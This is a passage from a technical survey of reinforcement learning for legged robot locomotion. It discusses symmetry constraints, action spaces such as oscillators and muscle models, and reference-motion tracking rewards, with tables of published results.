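The equivariant network satisfied its constraint exactly despite the uneven torques. Equivariance relates the action in one state to the action in the mirrored state, but does not require the robot ever to visit the mirrored state. Suppose a robot limps through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with a long left step and a short right one. If the robot starts from M_s(s₀) instead, the same policy takes it through M_s(s₀), M_s(s₁), M_s(s₂) and so on, with a long right step and a short left one. Both limps satisfy the constraint, and the starting pose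 determines which one appears.

For a gait to be symmetric, the robot must also reach the mirrored pose half a stride later. Leaving out its position along the track, and writing T for the duration of a stride, the condition is

s_{t+T/2} = M_s(s_t)

A simple model shows why equivariance does not ensure this. Let the policy choose each step's length from the length of the previous step, using the same rule for both feet:

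next step = 1.2 m − last step

If the first step is 0.6 m, every later step is also 0.6 m. If the first is a left step of 0.7 m, every right step is 0.5 m and every left step 0.7 m, forever. The average is 0.6 m in both cases, so a reward for average speed would not distinguish between them. Another rule also treats both feet alike:

next step = 0.9 m − half the last step

Starting from 0.7 m, this gives 0.55, 0.625 and 0.5875 m, and the limp fades. Both rules are equivariant, but only the second restores a symmetric gait after a disturbance.

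All four methods can still produce an asymmetric gait, even phase mirroring, which applies the same rule to each half of the cycle. Abdolhosseini and colleagues warn that a symmetric policy may favour a staggered stance, with the same foot always in front, because it helps with balance and agility. To rule out a limp directly, a designer has to score the gait itself, for example by adding a symmetry index to the reward. That score is delayed until each stride is complete.

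Scoring the gait would also discourage galloping, in which one foot of a pair consistently leads. Abdolhosseini and colleagues count three of the six common gaits of four-legged animals as fairly symmetric (walk, trot and rack), while the other three, used at high speed, are often asymmetric. An equivariant policy can gallop for the same reason it can limp. With the mirror loss, Yu's quadruped learned either to trot or gallop at 7 m/s, depending on the random seed.

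### Neutral states

A neutral state, such as standing upright with the feet side by side, is its own mirror image. In such a state, equivariance requires π(s) = M_a(π(s)), so the left and right legs must receive the same command. Without noise, every later state is symmetric too. So the robot can stand still or hop on both feet, but it cannot take a first step with one foot.

Nearby states are also a problem. If the policy's output changes by at most L times the change in its input, then for an equivariant policy

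‖π(s) − M_a(π(s))‖ ≤ L‖s − M_s(s)‖

If a pose differs from its mirror image by 0.01 radian, a strictly symmetric policy with Lipschitz constant L = 2 can produce an action that differs from its own mirror image by at most 0.02 radian. Smoothness penalties that reduce L lower this limit, and would therefore make it harder for such a policy to start walking.

The usual workaround is to start each episode with small random changes to the joint angles. Abdolhosseini and colleagues report that this worked in most cases, though the character still occasionally ended up hopping. The clock in phase mirroring avoids the problem because it makes the controller's input differ between the two halves of the cycle. Abreu and colleagues exclude states close to neutral from their symmetry loss.

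Hakoda and colleagues add a two-number flag, (1, 0), to the observation. The mirror map changes it to (0, 1), so no observation is its own mirror image. But the flag weakens the constraint, because the real robot always receives (1, 0). Equivariance relates the robot's action in one pose to the action for the mirrored pose with the flag (0, 1), which never occurs in operation. The policy can therefore behave differently in two mirrored poses without violating equivariance, although sharing one set of weights may still encourage similar behaviour.

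### Symmetric tasks with asymmetric movements

Mittal and colleagues distinguish symmetry of motion from symmetry of the task. A quadruped climbing a tall box has to use its legs unevenly, but it should climb a box behind it just as well as one in front. They trained an ANYmal quadruped with and without mirrored copies, then measured variation as the largest difference between its average returns for equivalent goals.

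| Task | Return, without copies | Return, with copies | Variation, without copies | Variation, with copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing a box | 15.5 | 17.5 | 1.02 | 0.12 |
| Pushing a cube | 16.3 | 18.4 | 2.26 | 0.42 |

The robot trained with mirrored copies climbed both forward and backward, and pushed the cube with whichever leg was closest. On a real ANYmal with worn actuators and an uneven payload, the policy trained without mirrored copies turned quickly before climbing, which often caused missteps and perception failures. The policy trained with them avoided those turns and climbed successfully, but the paper gives no success rates.

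Mirrored copies also outperformed the mirror loss in these experiments, whereas Abdolhosseini and colleagues had found them the least effective way to make gaits symmetric. The corrected PPO ratio probably explains part of the difference, but the studies also measured different things. Mittal and colleagues argue that the mirror loss pushes actions toward each other regardless of their returns, while mirrored copies favour the action with the higher return.

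In 2022, Rudin and colleagues trained policies that each walked in only one direction relative to the robot's body, and they left this asymmetry unfixed. Mirrored experience also fixed this asymmetry in *ANYmal Parkour* (Hoeller, Rudin and colleagues, 2023).

Hakoda and colleagues tested mirrored copies again, alongside an equivariant network and a method that uses the same half-body network for both sides, giving it the actual state to control the left and the mirrored state to control the right. In the basic version of this method, PPO limits the change in each side's action probability separately, so two increases of 20 percent can combine into one of 44 percent. The researchers' own version limits the combined change. The table gives the highest reward relative to ordinary PPO, averaged over five runs.

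| Task | Mirrored copies | Equivariant network | Half-body network | Half-body, combined limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid running | 1.27 | 1.14 | 1.27 | 1.33 |
| Small humanoid walking | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Quadruped walking | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Quadruped handstand | 0.96 | 0.26 | 1.03 | 1.15 |

For quadruped walking, the combined limit raised the reward by only 2.5 percent but matched ordinary PPO's best reward in less than half the iterations. These rewards do not show whether the gaits became more symmetric. Symmetry also did not always help on hardware. On a real Unitree A1, ordinary PPO and the combined limit each achieved ten handstands in ten attempts, while the equivariant network achieved six and the basic half-body network three.

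### Uneven bodies and loads

Real bodies are only approximately symmetric. If a worn left motor needs 20 N·m for a movement that the right motor makes with 10, giving both the same torque produces an uneven gait. A strictly equivariant policy cannot compensate unless its input reveals the difference. A mirror loss allows some compensation but penalizes the asymmetric actions it requires.

Yu and colleagues trained a humanoid to carry 10 kg in its right hand, and it learned to move its left side more vigorously despite the mirror loss. They attribute this asymmetry to the loss constraining actions instead of poses. The character also never carried the weight in its left hand during training, so the loss compared its actions with those for mirrored poses that it may rarely have reached.

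Another approach is to mirror the damage or the load along with the robot. A quadruped with a broken left knee is not symmetric, but its mirror image, with a broken right knee, is an equally valid training case. In *Symmetry-Guided Memory Augmentation for Efficient Locomotion Learning*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated an ANYmal with failures in its left front leg only and created the data for the other legs by mirroring. The policy received no direct information about which joint had failed.

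With the mirrored data, an ordinary policy performed better when the other legs failed but worse when the left front leg failed. The same observation could call for different actions depending on which leg was broken, so the policy took short, cautious steps. Adding a memory of recent observations solved this, presumably because the policy could infer the fault from how the robot had responded to earlier commands. With memory, the policy performed about as well as one trained by simulating failures in every leg.

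Adaptive Symmetry Learning, a method by Abreu and colleagues, instead adjusts the mirror map during training. In one example, one limb needs twice the normal torque and its counterpart needs three times. The correct map multiplies a torque by 3/2 when mapping it from the first limb to the second, and by 2/3 in the other direction, as long as neither motor reaches its limit. The method estimates such factors by comparing the policy's actions in original and mirrored states. It alternates between moving the map slightly toward the policy and moving the policy slightly toward the map.

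In tests on a simulated four-legged body with several kinds of imperfection, the method performed as well as or better than fixed symmetry losses in most scenarios. But because it learns the map from the policy's own behaviour, the map could reflect the policy's habits rather than the body's properties. If two legs both work normally but the policy consistently uses half as much torque in one as in the other, the fitted factor would move toward one half, and the symmetry loss would then help preserve the limp.

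## How the choice of action space limits gaits

A symmetry loss or an energy penalty makes some gaits less rewarding, but the policy can still command them. The action space defines what the policy's output numbers mean, so it affects which movements are possible and likely before any reward is applied. If each number is a torque, the policy can command any movement within the motors' strength, but random outputs make the body collapse. If the numbers set the length and rhythm of a step, random outputs already look a little like stepping, but the policy can't produce a somersault under any reward.

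### Torques, angles, velocities and muscles

Peng and van de Panne (2016), in *Learning Locomotion Skills Using DeepRL*, compared four kinds of action. For a joint at angle q, with velocity q̇ and action a, they are

torque: τ = a

target angle: τ = k_p(a − q) − k_d q̇

target velocity: τ = k_d(a − q̇)

muscle activation: active force = a · F₀ · f_l(length) · f_v(velocity)

A constant torque keeps accelerating a free joint, a constant target angle holds it in a pose, and a constant target velocity turns it steadily. Velocity control has no spring term to pull the joint back under load, so with a gain of k_d = 3 N·m·s/rad, a joint commanded to stay still gives way at 4 rad/s under a load of 12 N·m. A muscle can only pull, so a joint needs at least two to be driven in both directions. The force a muscle can produce depends on its length and how fast it is shortening, with F₀ as the maximum.

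The researchers trained a simulated biped, raptor and dog, all confined to a plane, to imitate reference motions. A score of 1 is the highest possible reward.

| Motion | Torque | Target velocity | Target angle | Muscle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biped walk | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Biped run | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Raptor run | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Dog bound | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

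Torque control performed worst on the more complex bodies. Its performance also fell faster when the policy acted less often, because a torque stays fixed until the next action while a feedback controller keeps correcting. Muscle policies usually learned slowly, but the researchers judged their movement the most natural. These policies had also received the most tuning, including about 50 hours of optimization for the muscle parameters.

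One torque policy gave the dog an unnatural jitter that made it surprisingly robust on bumpy ground. Peng and van de Panne suspect that the jitter exploited the fall detector by keeping the dog's trunk from resting on the ground long enough to trigger it.

Later work narrowed the result. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found that without a motion to imitate, target angles often speed up early learning but have only a limited advantage over torques. A reference motion supplies a good default target, which the policy only has to adjust. The benchmarks were also designed around torque control, which may have disadvantaged target angles. *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2023) compared torques, velocities and angles and found none best overall. Target angles remain the usual choice for quadrupeds, although *Learning-based legged locomotion; state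 of the art and future perspectives* (2024) notes that torque policies have also worked on quadrupeds and bipeds.

### Gains and action scale as a constraint

The gains of the feedback controller are a constraint that is easy to overlook. For a freely swinging leg with inertia I, ignoring gravity, the target-angle formula gives

I q̈ + k_d q̇ + k_p q = k_p a

This is a low-pass filter between the target and the actual angle. The joint follows targets that change slowly compared with √(k_p/I) and barely responds to much faster ones. The table compares the gains that Bohlinger and Peters chose with a softer pair, for an assumed inertia of 0.1 kg·m².

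| | k_p = 60, k_d = 3 | k_p = 15, k_d = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a 2 Hz target swing that the joint reproduces | 103% | 80% |
| Share of a 15 Hz target swing | 6.9% | 1.7% |
| Torque at rest, target 0.25 radian away | 15 N·m | 3.75 N·m |
| Target offset needed to hold 12 N·m | 0.2 radian | 0.8 radian |

Softer gains suppress vibration better, but the policy must then set the target angle much further from the joint's actual angle to hold up the same load. If the action scale limits targets to within 0.25 radian of the joint's default angle, the joint will sag under this load with the softer gains.

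The action scale limits torque only when the gain is low enough. Jia, Roche and How (2026), in *Feedback-Modulated Harmonic Policies for Quadruped Locomotion*, trained one policy that sets targets up to 0.9 radian from the reference pose, with k_p = 110. At full range this gain would produce 99 N·m, but the simulated motors can deliver only 24 N·m, which they reach when the target is 0.22 radian from the measured angle. Moving the target further adds no torque, so a policy that switched between the two extremes would in effect use on-off torque control. The training objective discourages this by penalizing targets more than 0.1 radian from the measured angle.

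Target angles do not rule out any particular torque either. A policy that observes q and q̇ can obtain a torque τ at the moment it acts by choosing

a = q + (τ + k_d q̇) / k_p

as long as this target is within bounds. *Learning-based legged locomotion* accordingly treats target-angle policies as another form of torque control, in which the joint never actually reaches its target.

The filter also does not prevent the feet from vibrating. With the stiffer gains, a target swinging 0.25 radian either way at 15 Hz still moves the joint by 0.017 radian, which moves the end of a 25 cm shank by about 4 mm.

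### Trajectory generators and residual actions

A stricter approach is to supply the rhythm of walking from outside the policy. Iscen, Caluwaerts and colleagues (2019), in *Policies Modulating Trajectory Generators*, used a formula that produces periodic leg movements, and let the policy both adjust the formula's parameters and correct its output:

u = u_tg + u_fb

Here u_tg comes from the generator and u_fb from the policy. On the Minitaur quadruped, each leg can swing and extend. The generator advances a shared phase φ and computes

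φ ← φ + 2πfΔt

swing = C + α cos t′

extension = h + A sin t′ + θ cos t′

For each leg, t′ is the shared phase plus a fixed offset, stretched so that the foot can spend different amounts of time in the air and on the ground. The policy chooses the frequency f, stride amplitude α and walking height h. The designer fixes the offsets between legs, which determine the gait, as well as the swing's centre C, the foot lift A and the slope adjustment θ.

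The policy also outputs eight corrections, making 11 outputs in all. Its seven inputs are roll, pitch, their rates of change, the target speed, and the sine and cosine of the phase. A linear policy therefore needs only 77 weights, and in some runs the policy learned to walk at a target speed in fewer than 1,000 episodes. Without the generator, policies trained with the same algorithms learned to walk but could not fully keep up with changes in the target speed.

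In 2018, Tan and colleagues used residual actions, in which the policy adds corrections to a fixed motion. Iscen and colleagues argue that such a policy can change the gait only near the fixed pattern, whereas theirs can also change the gait's frequency.

The limit on the residual determines how far the policy can depart from the original motion. If the fixed motion lifts a foot 5 cm and the residual can change this by at most 2 cm, the commanded lift is always between 3 and 7 cm. This prevents the policy from commanding the foot to drag, but also from stepping onto a 15 cm stair. Generous limits largely remove the constraint. When Iscen and colleagues supplied a crude bounding pattern, the policy trained with one learning algorithm used its corrections to override much of the pattern and jumped forward instead.

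### Oscillators for each leg

Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2022), in *CPG-RL*, removed the corrections, so that the policy can move the legs only through oscillators. The name refers to central pattern generators, circuits in the spinal cord that produce rhythmic movement. Each leg of a Unitree A1 has its own oscillator, with amplitude r, phase θ and direction φ:

r̈ = a(a(μ − r)/4 − ṙ), θ̇ = ω, φ̇ = ψ

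Every hundredth of a second, the policy chooses μ, ω and ψ for each leg. The constant a is 150, which makes r complete 95 percent of a change in μ within about 63 milliseconds. The oscillator then determines where the foot should be relative to the hip:

x = −d(r − 1) cos θ cos φ

y = −d(r − 1) cos θ sin φ

z = −h + g sin θ

The policy does not control the step scale d, body height h or foot lift g. While the foot is on the ground, a smaller constant replaces g and presses the foot slightly into the floor. Software converts the foot positions into joint angles, which a feedback controller tracks. Since μ must be between 1 and 2, the foot can move by at most d in either direction. The frequency ω cannot exceed 4.5 cycles per second. The oscillators do not influence one another, so the policy has to coordinate the legs itself, and it learned an approximate trot.

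Bellegarda and Ijspeert also trained policies that set joint angles directly, with the same short reward. These policies earned similar returns but took tiny steps with the front legs and held both rear legs in the air. The gaits became stranger as training continued, even though the return had stopped rising. Sometimes the policies worked in another simulator only within a window of fewer than 50 training iterations.

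A reward with more terms, including air time and joint acceleration, gave the joint-angle policies more natural gaits. In the second simulator, they reached 0.486 m/s for a forward command of 0.5 m/s, compared with 0.494 m/s for the oscillator policy. For a sideways command of 0.5 m/s, joint-angle policies reached only 0.26 m/s. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the action space, because the oscillator policies also observed the phase of each leg. Iscen and colleagues found that a clock signal alone helped in a simple drawing task, though less than their generator did.

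The limit on ω also lets a policy stop the phase with the foot at ground level and vary μ between 1 and 2 at 15 Hz. According to the equations, the commanded foot position would then vibrate by about a fifth of d in each direction. The experiments do not report such a gait, but the action space allows it.

### Fourier series and built-in gaits

Jia and colleagues describe each joint's motion with a Fourier series, a sum of sine and cosine waves at multiples of one basic frequency. Their policy chooses a basic frequency between 1 and 5.5 Hz and the sizes of three waves, then makes limited adjustments as the robot moves. With a basic frequency of 5 Hz, the fastest wave runs at 15 Hz and can have coefficients of up to 0.3 radian at the hip. This action space includes fairly violent shaking, and they rely on energy and tracking penalties to discourage it.

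The Fourier policy was compared with one that outputs joint angles directly, using the same observations and training objective. With randomized physics during training, the two performed about equally well at a commanded 1 m/s. At 4 m/s, the direct policy reached 3.78 m/s, while the Fourier policy reached 2.86 m/s, or 3.28 m/s with additional joint measurements. None of the policies fell. Each figure comes from a single trained policy. The direct policy's internal activity was dominated by the frequency of its foot movements and twice that frequency, so it had developed a rhythm without a Fourier series.

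*A Trainable CPG Framework for Quadruped Locomotion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fixes more of the gait in advance. A fixed network of eight oscillating neurons supplies the rhythm for a walk, trot, pace, bound or pronk (a jump from all four feet). The user chooses the gait, and the policy sets only six quantities, such as step length, body height and turning. In simulation, the robot completed 99.4 percent of its switches between gaits. Training needed no reward for footfall timing, because the policy cannot choose a different gait. The reward still has nine regularizers, including penalties for energy use and slipping feet.

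### Walking without feedback

Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, tested how far a rhythm gets without any information about the body. Each joint follows a sine wave:

q_desired = A sin(θ + φ) + b

The phase θ advances at one speed while the sine is positive and another while it is negative. An optimizer chooses the amplitudes A, offsets b, phase shifts φ and the two speeds by trying many combinations. The table compares the oscillators with PPO and SAC (soft actor-critic), an algorithm that learns from stored experience. Higher scores are better.

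| Task | Oscillators | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,235 | 796 | 4,514 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,400 | 1,770 | 10,538 |
| Hopper | 1,241 | 1,817 | 4,039 |
| Swimmer | 356 | 334 | 240 |
| Walker | 1,508 | 1,817 | 3,192 |

The published table lists identical scores and errors for PPO on Hopper and Walker, so one entry may be a copying mistake. On average, the oscillators had 800 times fewer parameters than PPO's networks and 27,000 times fewer than SAC's. They scored far below SAC on most tasks, but their scores show that these long-used benchmarks require less skill than one might expect.

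The ranking reversed on a real, cat-sized quadruped with springs in its joints. SAC reached 0.81 m/s in simulation but only 0.04 m/s on the robot, because it had learned rapidly changing commands. The oscillators reached 0.55 m/s in simulation and 0.36 m/s on the robot, the fastest walk recorded for that robot. Both methods set joint angles, so the feedback controller alone did not prevent SAC's jerky movement. However, SAC was trained without randomized physics or smoothness penalties, which engineers normally use before transferring a policy to a robot. The oscillators cannot respond to a push, recover from a fall or steer toward a goal.

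### Muscle-driven models

Another way to restrict movement is to give the simulated body realistic actuators. Muscles respond with a delay, weaken as they shorten faster and can store energy in their tendons, so they might make unnatural gaits harder to produce. Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations*, tested this on four human models with between 18 and 90 muscles. The policies did not imitate recorded motion, and the reward was

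r = r_speed − c_effort − c_pain

The speed term stops increasing at 1.2 m/s. The effort term penalizes the cube of muscle activity, sudden changes in muscle commands and the number of active muscles. A heavy effort penalty from the start made training collapse, so the algorithm raises the weight on muscle activity while the model walks well and lowers it otherwise.

Policies saved muscle effort by bending the knee backward against its mechanical limit and letting the joint hold the leg straight. The pain term therefore penalizes torque at the joint limits, as well as ground forces above 1.2 times body weight. Policies trained to run often crossed their legs and hopped, which required another penalty for the legs hitting each other.

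The simpler models stayed within one standard deviation of human data for 67 and 73 percent of the gait cycle, and the models with 90 and 80 muscles did so for 50 and 43 percent. These figures are for the most human-like policy from ten training runs, with penalty weights chosen using human data. A conventional reflex-based controller scored 68 percent on the simplest model, but on uneven ground it averaged only 2.5 metres, compared with 10.4 for the learned policy.

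Zhou and colleagues combined the two approaches in 2026. A fixed reflex controller turns delayed signals about muscle length, speed and force into commands for 18 muscles. The policy adjusts only four of the reflex parameters:

p = p₀(1 + 0.5a)

An action of 0 leaves a reflex parameter unchanged, while an action of 1 raises it by half. Two other policies, used for comparison, control all 18 muscles directly, and one of them uses an exploration method designed for muscles. A score of 100 means the average curve stays entirely within the human range.

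| Controller | Joint angles, 0.8 m/s | Joint angles, 1.2 m/s | Ground force, 0.8 m/s | Ground force, 1.2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four reflex parameters | 81 | 92 | 77 | 89 |
| Direct muscle control | 39 | 76 | 36 | 22 |
| Direct control, muscle-specific exploration | 44 | 41 | 40 | 0 |

Realistic actuators alone are evidently not enough, since all three controllers used the same muscles. The reflexes probably explain much of the difference, but Zhou and colleagues did not score the unadjusted reflex controller on these measures. They showed that learning made the reflex controller more robust. When the calf's soleus muscle lost 17 percent of its strength, the learned policy slowed to 0.95 m/s but walked for the full 25 seconds, while the unadjusted controller fell after 1.3 seconds.

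### What a hard limit costs

A policy confined to steps of at most 20 cm cannot command a longer one, even if it would be faster. But the limit applies only to commands, and the robot's actual movement may differ from them. A foot commanded to follow a neat arc can still slip, so Liu and colleagues penalize slipping. Several of Jia's policies walked in simulation but crouched or pitched back and forth on the real robot, so the team added penalties on posture and contact.

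The limits also exclude useful movements. Mittal and colleagues observe that oscillators push policies toward symmetrical, wave-like motion, which does not suit climbing a tall box. CPG-RL tested foot lifts of up to 12 cm, and the policy cannot command a higher one to clear an obstacle. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolutionary Trajectory Generator* (2021) criticizes hand-designed generators for failing to adapt to their surroundings. Designers can instead learn a restricted action space from motion data, but the available movements then depend on the recordings.

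A built-in gait looks natural partly because the designer chose it. If a robot can only trot, its trot is not evidence that the reward favours trotting, and training cannot find another gait that might use less energy. This restriction may be worthwhile for steady walking on fairly flat ground, since the designer knows roughly what the legs should do and the policy has much less to learn. For climbing, jumping or recovering from a fall, joint-angle actions with penalties are usually better, even though they leave more room for degenerate gaits.

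## Tracking a reference motion

A built-in gait limits a policy to rhythms that an engineer can write as a formula. Motion tracking uses a recording instead. At every time step, the reward measures how closely the simulated body matches the pose recorded for that step. Animators had rewarded resemblance to reference motions before *DeepMimic* (2018), which extended the approach to flips, kicks and cartwheels. Many current humanoid controllers follow its design.

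### The DeepMimic reward

Peng and colleagues trained each skill from a clip lasting roughly half a second to five seconds. The correct pose depends on the moment in the clip, so the policy receives a phase variable φ along with the state of the body. φ rises steadily from 0 at the start of the clip to 1 at the end. For walking and other cyclic movements, it then returns to 0. The reward at each step is

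r = 0.7 r_imitation + 0.3 r_task

r_imitation = 0.65 r_pose + 0.1 r_velocity + 0.15 r_end + 0.1 r_mass

with the four parts

r_pose = exp(−2 Σ (joint angle error)²)

r_velocity = exp(−0.1 Σ (joint velocity error)²)

r_end = exp(−40 Σ (hand or foot position error)²)

r_mass = exp(−10 (centre-of-mass position error)²)

Angles are in radians and positions in metres. Each part equals 1 for a perfect match and approaches 0 as the error grows. A single joint 0.3 radians from its recorded angle lowers r_imitation by 0.107, and a foot 10 cm out of place lowers it by 0.049.

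The task reward depends on the goal. For travel in a direction d at speed v* or faster, it is

r_task = exp(−2.5 max(0, v* − v·d)²)

where v is the velocity of the centre of mass. Since the task reward contributes at most 0.3, ignoring the recording rarely pays. A body that slid toward its goal with locked legs could collect the full 0.3 but would lose much of the 0.7 available for imitation.

### Where episodes start and end

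The exponential reward terms give almost no guidance when the body is far from the recorded pose. If both hands and both feet are half a metre out of place, r_end is exp(−40), and moving them 10 cm closer still leaves it near zero. A policy that always starts at the beginning of a backflip also has to learn the movement in order. Until it can land, jumping earns less reward than staying upright, so training discourages the jump.

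Peng and colleagues start each episode at a random moment in the reference clip, with the body in the pose and at the velocity recorded for that moment. Some episodes begin in mid-air, which lets the policy practise landing before it has learned to jump. Peng and colleagues also end an episode as soon as the torso or head touches the ground.

They tested both choices by removing one at a time. A score of 1 is the highest possible return.

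| Skill | Both | Random start, no early ending | Fixed start, early ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Spinkick | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| Sideflip | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Backflip | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.73 |

Early termination matters most for the acrobatic skills. Without it, training can produce a character that falls and mimes the movement on the ground. The effect of random starts is harder to see in the scores. The backflip policy trained from a fixed start scored only 0.06 less than the full method, but it made a small backward hop and stayed upright instead of flipping. Most of these figures come from a single training run, although Peng and colleagues report consistent behaviour across repeated runs.

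### What imitation does to the task

The same researchers also trained policies with only one of the two rewards and tested each policy 100 times.

| Task | Both rewards | Imitation only | Task only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick a target | 99% | 19% | 55% |
| Throw a ball at a target | 75% | 5% | 93% |

With the task reward alone, the character ran to the target carrying the ball instead of throwing it. Having to imitate a baseball pitch prevented this but lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points. For the kick, imitation raised the success rate by 44 points, probably because a spinkick is hard to discover by random exploration. A reference motion can therefore help when the recorded movement suits the task.

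The policies could also depart from their recordings to some extent. One trained on a landing from a jump on flat ground learned to land from a two-metre ledge, and one trained on a straight walk learned to turn along a winding beam. But a simulated Atlas robot imitating a walk on flat ground climbed stairs with an awkward gait.

### From animated characters to humanoid robots

Early robotic trackers usually needed separate tuning for each short movement. *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) used one set of training settings for recordings several minutes long. Its reward has four terms for tracking the position, orientation, linear velocity and angular velocity of selected body parts. Three penalties discourage joint positions near their limits, abrupt changes in action and collisions between body parts. Two more terms can keep the robot close to its recorded path across the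 room. By comparison, the hand-written quadruped reward published by Escontrela and colleagues had 15 terms.

*DeepMimic* compared the hands and feet with fixed positions in the world. After a push or a slip, a real robot can reach such targets only with a sudden correction. *BeyondMimic* moves the targets with the robot. If the robot has drifted 20 cm to the left and turned 10 degrees, the targets for its arms and legs shift and turn by the same amount. Their height still comes from the recording, so a robot that crouches when the recorded motion is upright does not match them.

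Long recordings also contain easy and difficult passages. The training program divides each recording into one-second segments and starts more episodes in segments that tend to precede a failure. Policies trained this way completed three long recordings after 8,000 to 10,000 iterations, while policies trained without this method still failed at a cartwheel, a spinning jump and a balancing movement after 30,000.

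Policies trained this way completed all 25 long recordings the team tested in a second simulator. On a real Unitree G1, the team ran 29 of the harder passages, including consecutive cartwheels, sprints and jumps with a full turn. The paper gives no success rate for the real robot but mentions occasional failures when the robot misjudged its own position, for example while getting up.

Each of these policies follows one recording. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *PHUMA*, extended the method so that one policy could follow many. They trained it on 73 hours of movement from motion capture and video, and gave it the next 1.9 seconds of the reference as input. It followed 79 percent of unfamiliar test motions to within half a metre, compared with 47 percent without the preview. The success rate was 76 percent in a second simulator, a much smaller drop than in *PolySim*, whose policies were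 trained without randomized physics. Lee and colleagues kept nine reward terms, six for tracking and three as penalties.

### Retargeting errors

The reward can be short partly because the reference motion now contains much of the specification. A G1 is smaller than most adults and has fewer joints, so software must first retarget every recording. Even the choice of scale can introduce errors. Suppose a person's pelvis moves 0.5 m forward over a planted foot. If the software scales the legs by 0.7 but the pelvis's path by 0.9, the pelvis moves 0.45 m forward while the foot moves only 0.35 m backward relative to it. The planted foot therefore slides 10 cm, and the policy earns reward for reproducing the slide.

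In *Retargeting Matters*, Araújo, Ze and colleagues (2025) measured how much such errors matter. They converted 21 motions, from walking to martial arts, for the G1 with three open methods: PHC, ProtoMotions and their own GMR. They also used versions supplied by the robot's manufacturer, Unitree. They trained a separate policy on each version of each motion with BeyondMimic. An attempt succeeded if the robot reached the end of the motion without its torso departing too far from the recorded height or orientation.

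For 14 of the 21 motions, the retargeting method made almost no difference. The largest failures in the second simulator coincided with visible faults in the reference:

| Motion | PHC | ProtoMotions | GMR | Unitree | Fault in the worst version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dance 1 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | Body parts below the floor |
| Dance 2 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | Body parts below the floor |
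| Run with stops | 74% | 26% | 100% | 100% | Legs passing through each other |
| Dance 5 | 100% | 100% | 51% | 100% | Sudden jumps in the waist angles |

Araújo and colleagues conclude that ground penetration, self-intersection and abrupt changes in joint angle can all prevent reliable tracking. Their evidence is that these faults coincide with tracking failures; they did not repair one fault in isolation and retrain on the otherwise unchanged motion. Their own height correction may have caused some of the penetration, which reached 60 cm in one case. PHC's standard correction had left some motions floating by 30 cm or more, so they replaced it with one that sets the average height of the lowest body part to zero. This puts the lowest body part underground in any frame where its height is below that average.

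The first pose also affects success, because the robot has to reach it from its normal stance. A policy for one turning motion that had been retargeted with PHC succeeded in 14 percent of attempts when it started at the first frame and in all attempts when it started at the fiftieth. With Unitree's version of that motion, starting at the fiftieth frame raised success from 47 to 100 percent.

### Fidelity and physical plausibility

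Lee and colleagues drew a different conclusion from their comparison of retargeting methods. They tested GMR, ordinary inverse kinematics, which solves for joint angles that place the body parts where they should be, and a method called SINK. SINK changes the proportions of a digital human to match the robot, then applies the recorded pose. They added terms to SINK for joint limits, ground contact and sliding feet, and trained one policy on each resulting collection of motions.

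In the table, a frame is faithful if joint positions are within 10 cm of the source and limb orientations are within 10 degrees. The contact columns give the share of frames in which feet that should be touching the floor are within 1 cm of it, above or below. Success requires staying within 15 cm of the reference.

| Retargeting | Faithful | No penetration | No floating | Tracking success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
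| Inverse kinematics | 28% | 48% | 56% | 70.5% |
| GMR | 56% | 100% | 15% | 84.0% |
| SINK | 95% | 15% | 96% | 89.1% |
| SINK, joint limits | 95% | 15% | 96% | 87.0% |
| The same, ground contact | 95% | 97% | 100% | 90.0% |
| The same, anti-sliding | 95% | 97% | 100% | 89.9% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that fidelity to the source motion matters most, and that physical repairs add little once fidelity is high. The SINK rows support this, since removing nearly all the penetration raised success by only about three points. The switch from inverse kinematics to GMR is weaker evidence because it also eliminated penetration.

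Their other experiments make the conclusion less certain. The test references in the table came from the full version of SINK, so the test favoured policies trained on similar references. When the team retargeted the test motions with GMR and allowed errors of up to half a metre, the advantage of greater fidelity almost disappeared. Policies trained on AMASS, a motion-capture collection, scored 80.3 percent with inverse kinematics, 80.0 with GMR, 81.6 with SINK and 83.4 with all the physical terms.

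The team also removed one physical term at a time from the complete method, again using GMR test references. Success fell from 94.6 percent to 90.5 without the ground-contact term and 91.0 without the joint-limit term, but only to 94.2 without the anti-sliding term. Removing the contact term also reduced fidelity by three points, so even this test does not fully separate the two.

The results of Lee and of Araújo conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Lee's penetration measure counts errors of just over a centimetre, while the faults that coincided with failure in Araújo's study included body parts more than half a metre underground. A policy can correct a small, consistent height error by keeping its feet on the floor, but it has to depart from the recorded pose to correct legs that pass through each other. Lee also averaged over thousands of motions, which can hide a severe fault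 in a few of them. Some of the faults in Araújo's study would also count as poor fidelity by Lee's measure, since a waist that suddenly jumps no longer matches the source.

In *Human2Humanoid*, Huang and colleagues found that removing either the term that preserves hand and foot movement or the terms for foot contact and height lowered tracking success from 92.8 to 85.7 percent.

Choosing which recordings to use had a larger effect than any of these repairs. Lee and colleagues started with 231 hours of motion, mostly reconstructed from internet video, and discarded clips with excessive jerk, poor foot contact, implausible balance or an unusual pelvis height. Training on the remaining 62 hours raised the success rate from 50.6 to 87.0 percent. The filter rejects clips in which the pelvis drops below 0.6 metres, so the policy has few examples of deep crouching or lying down.

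### Retargeting inside the simulator

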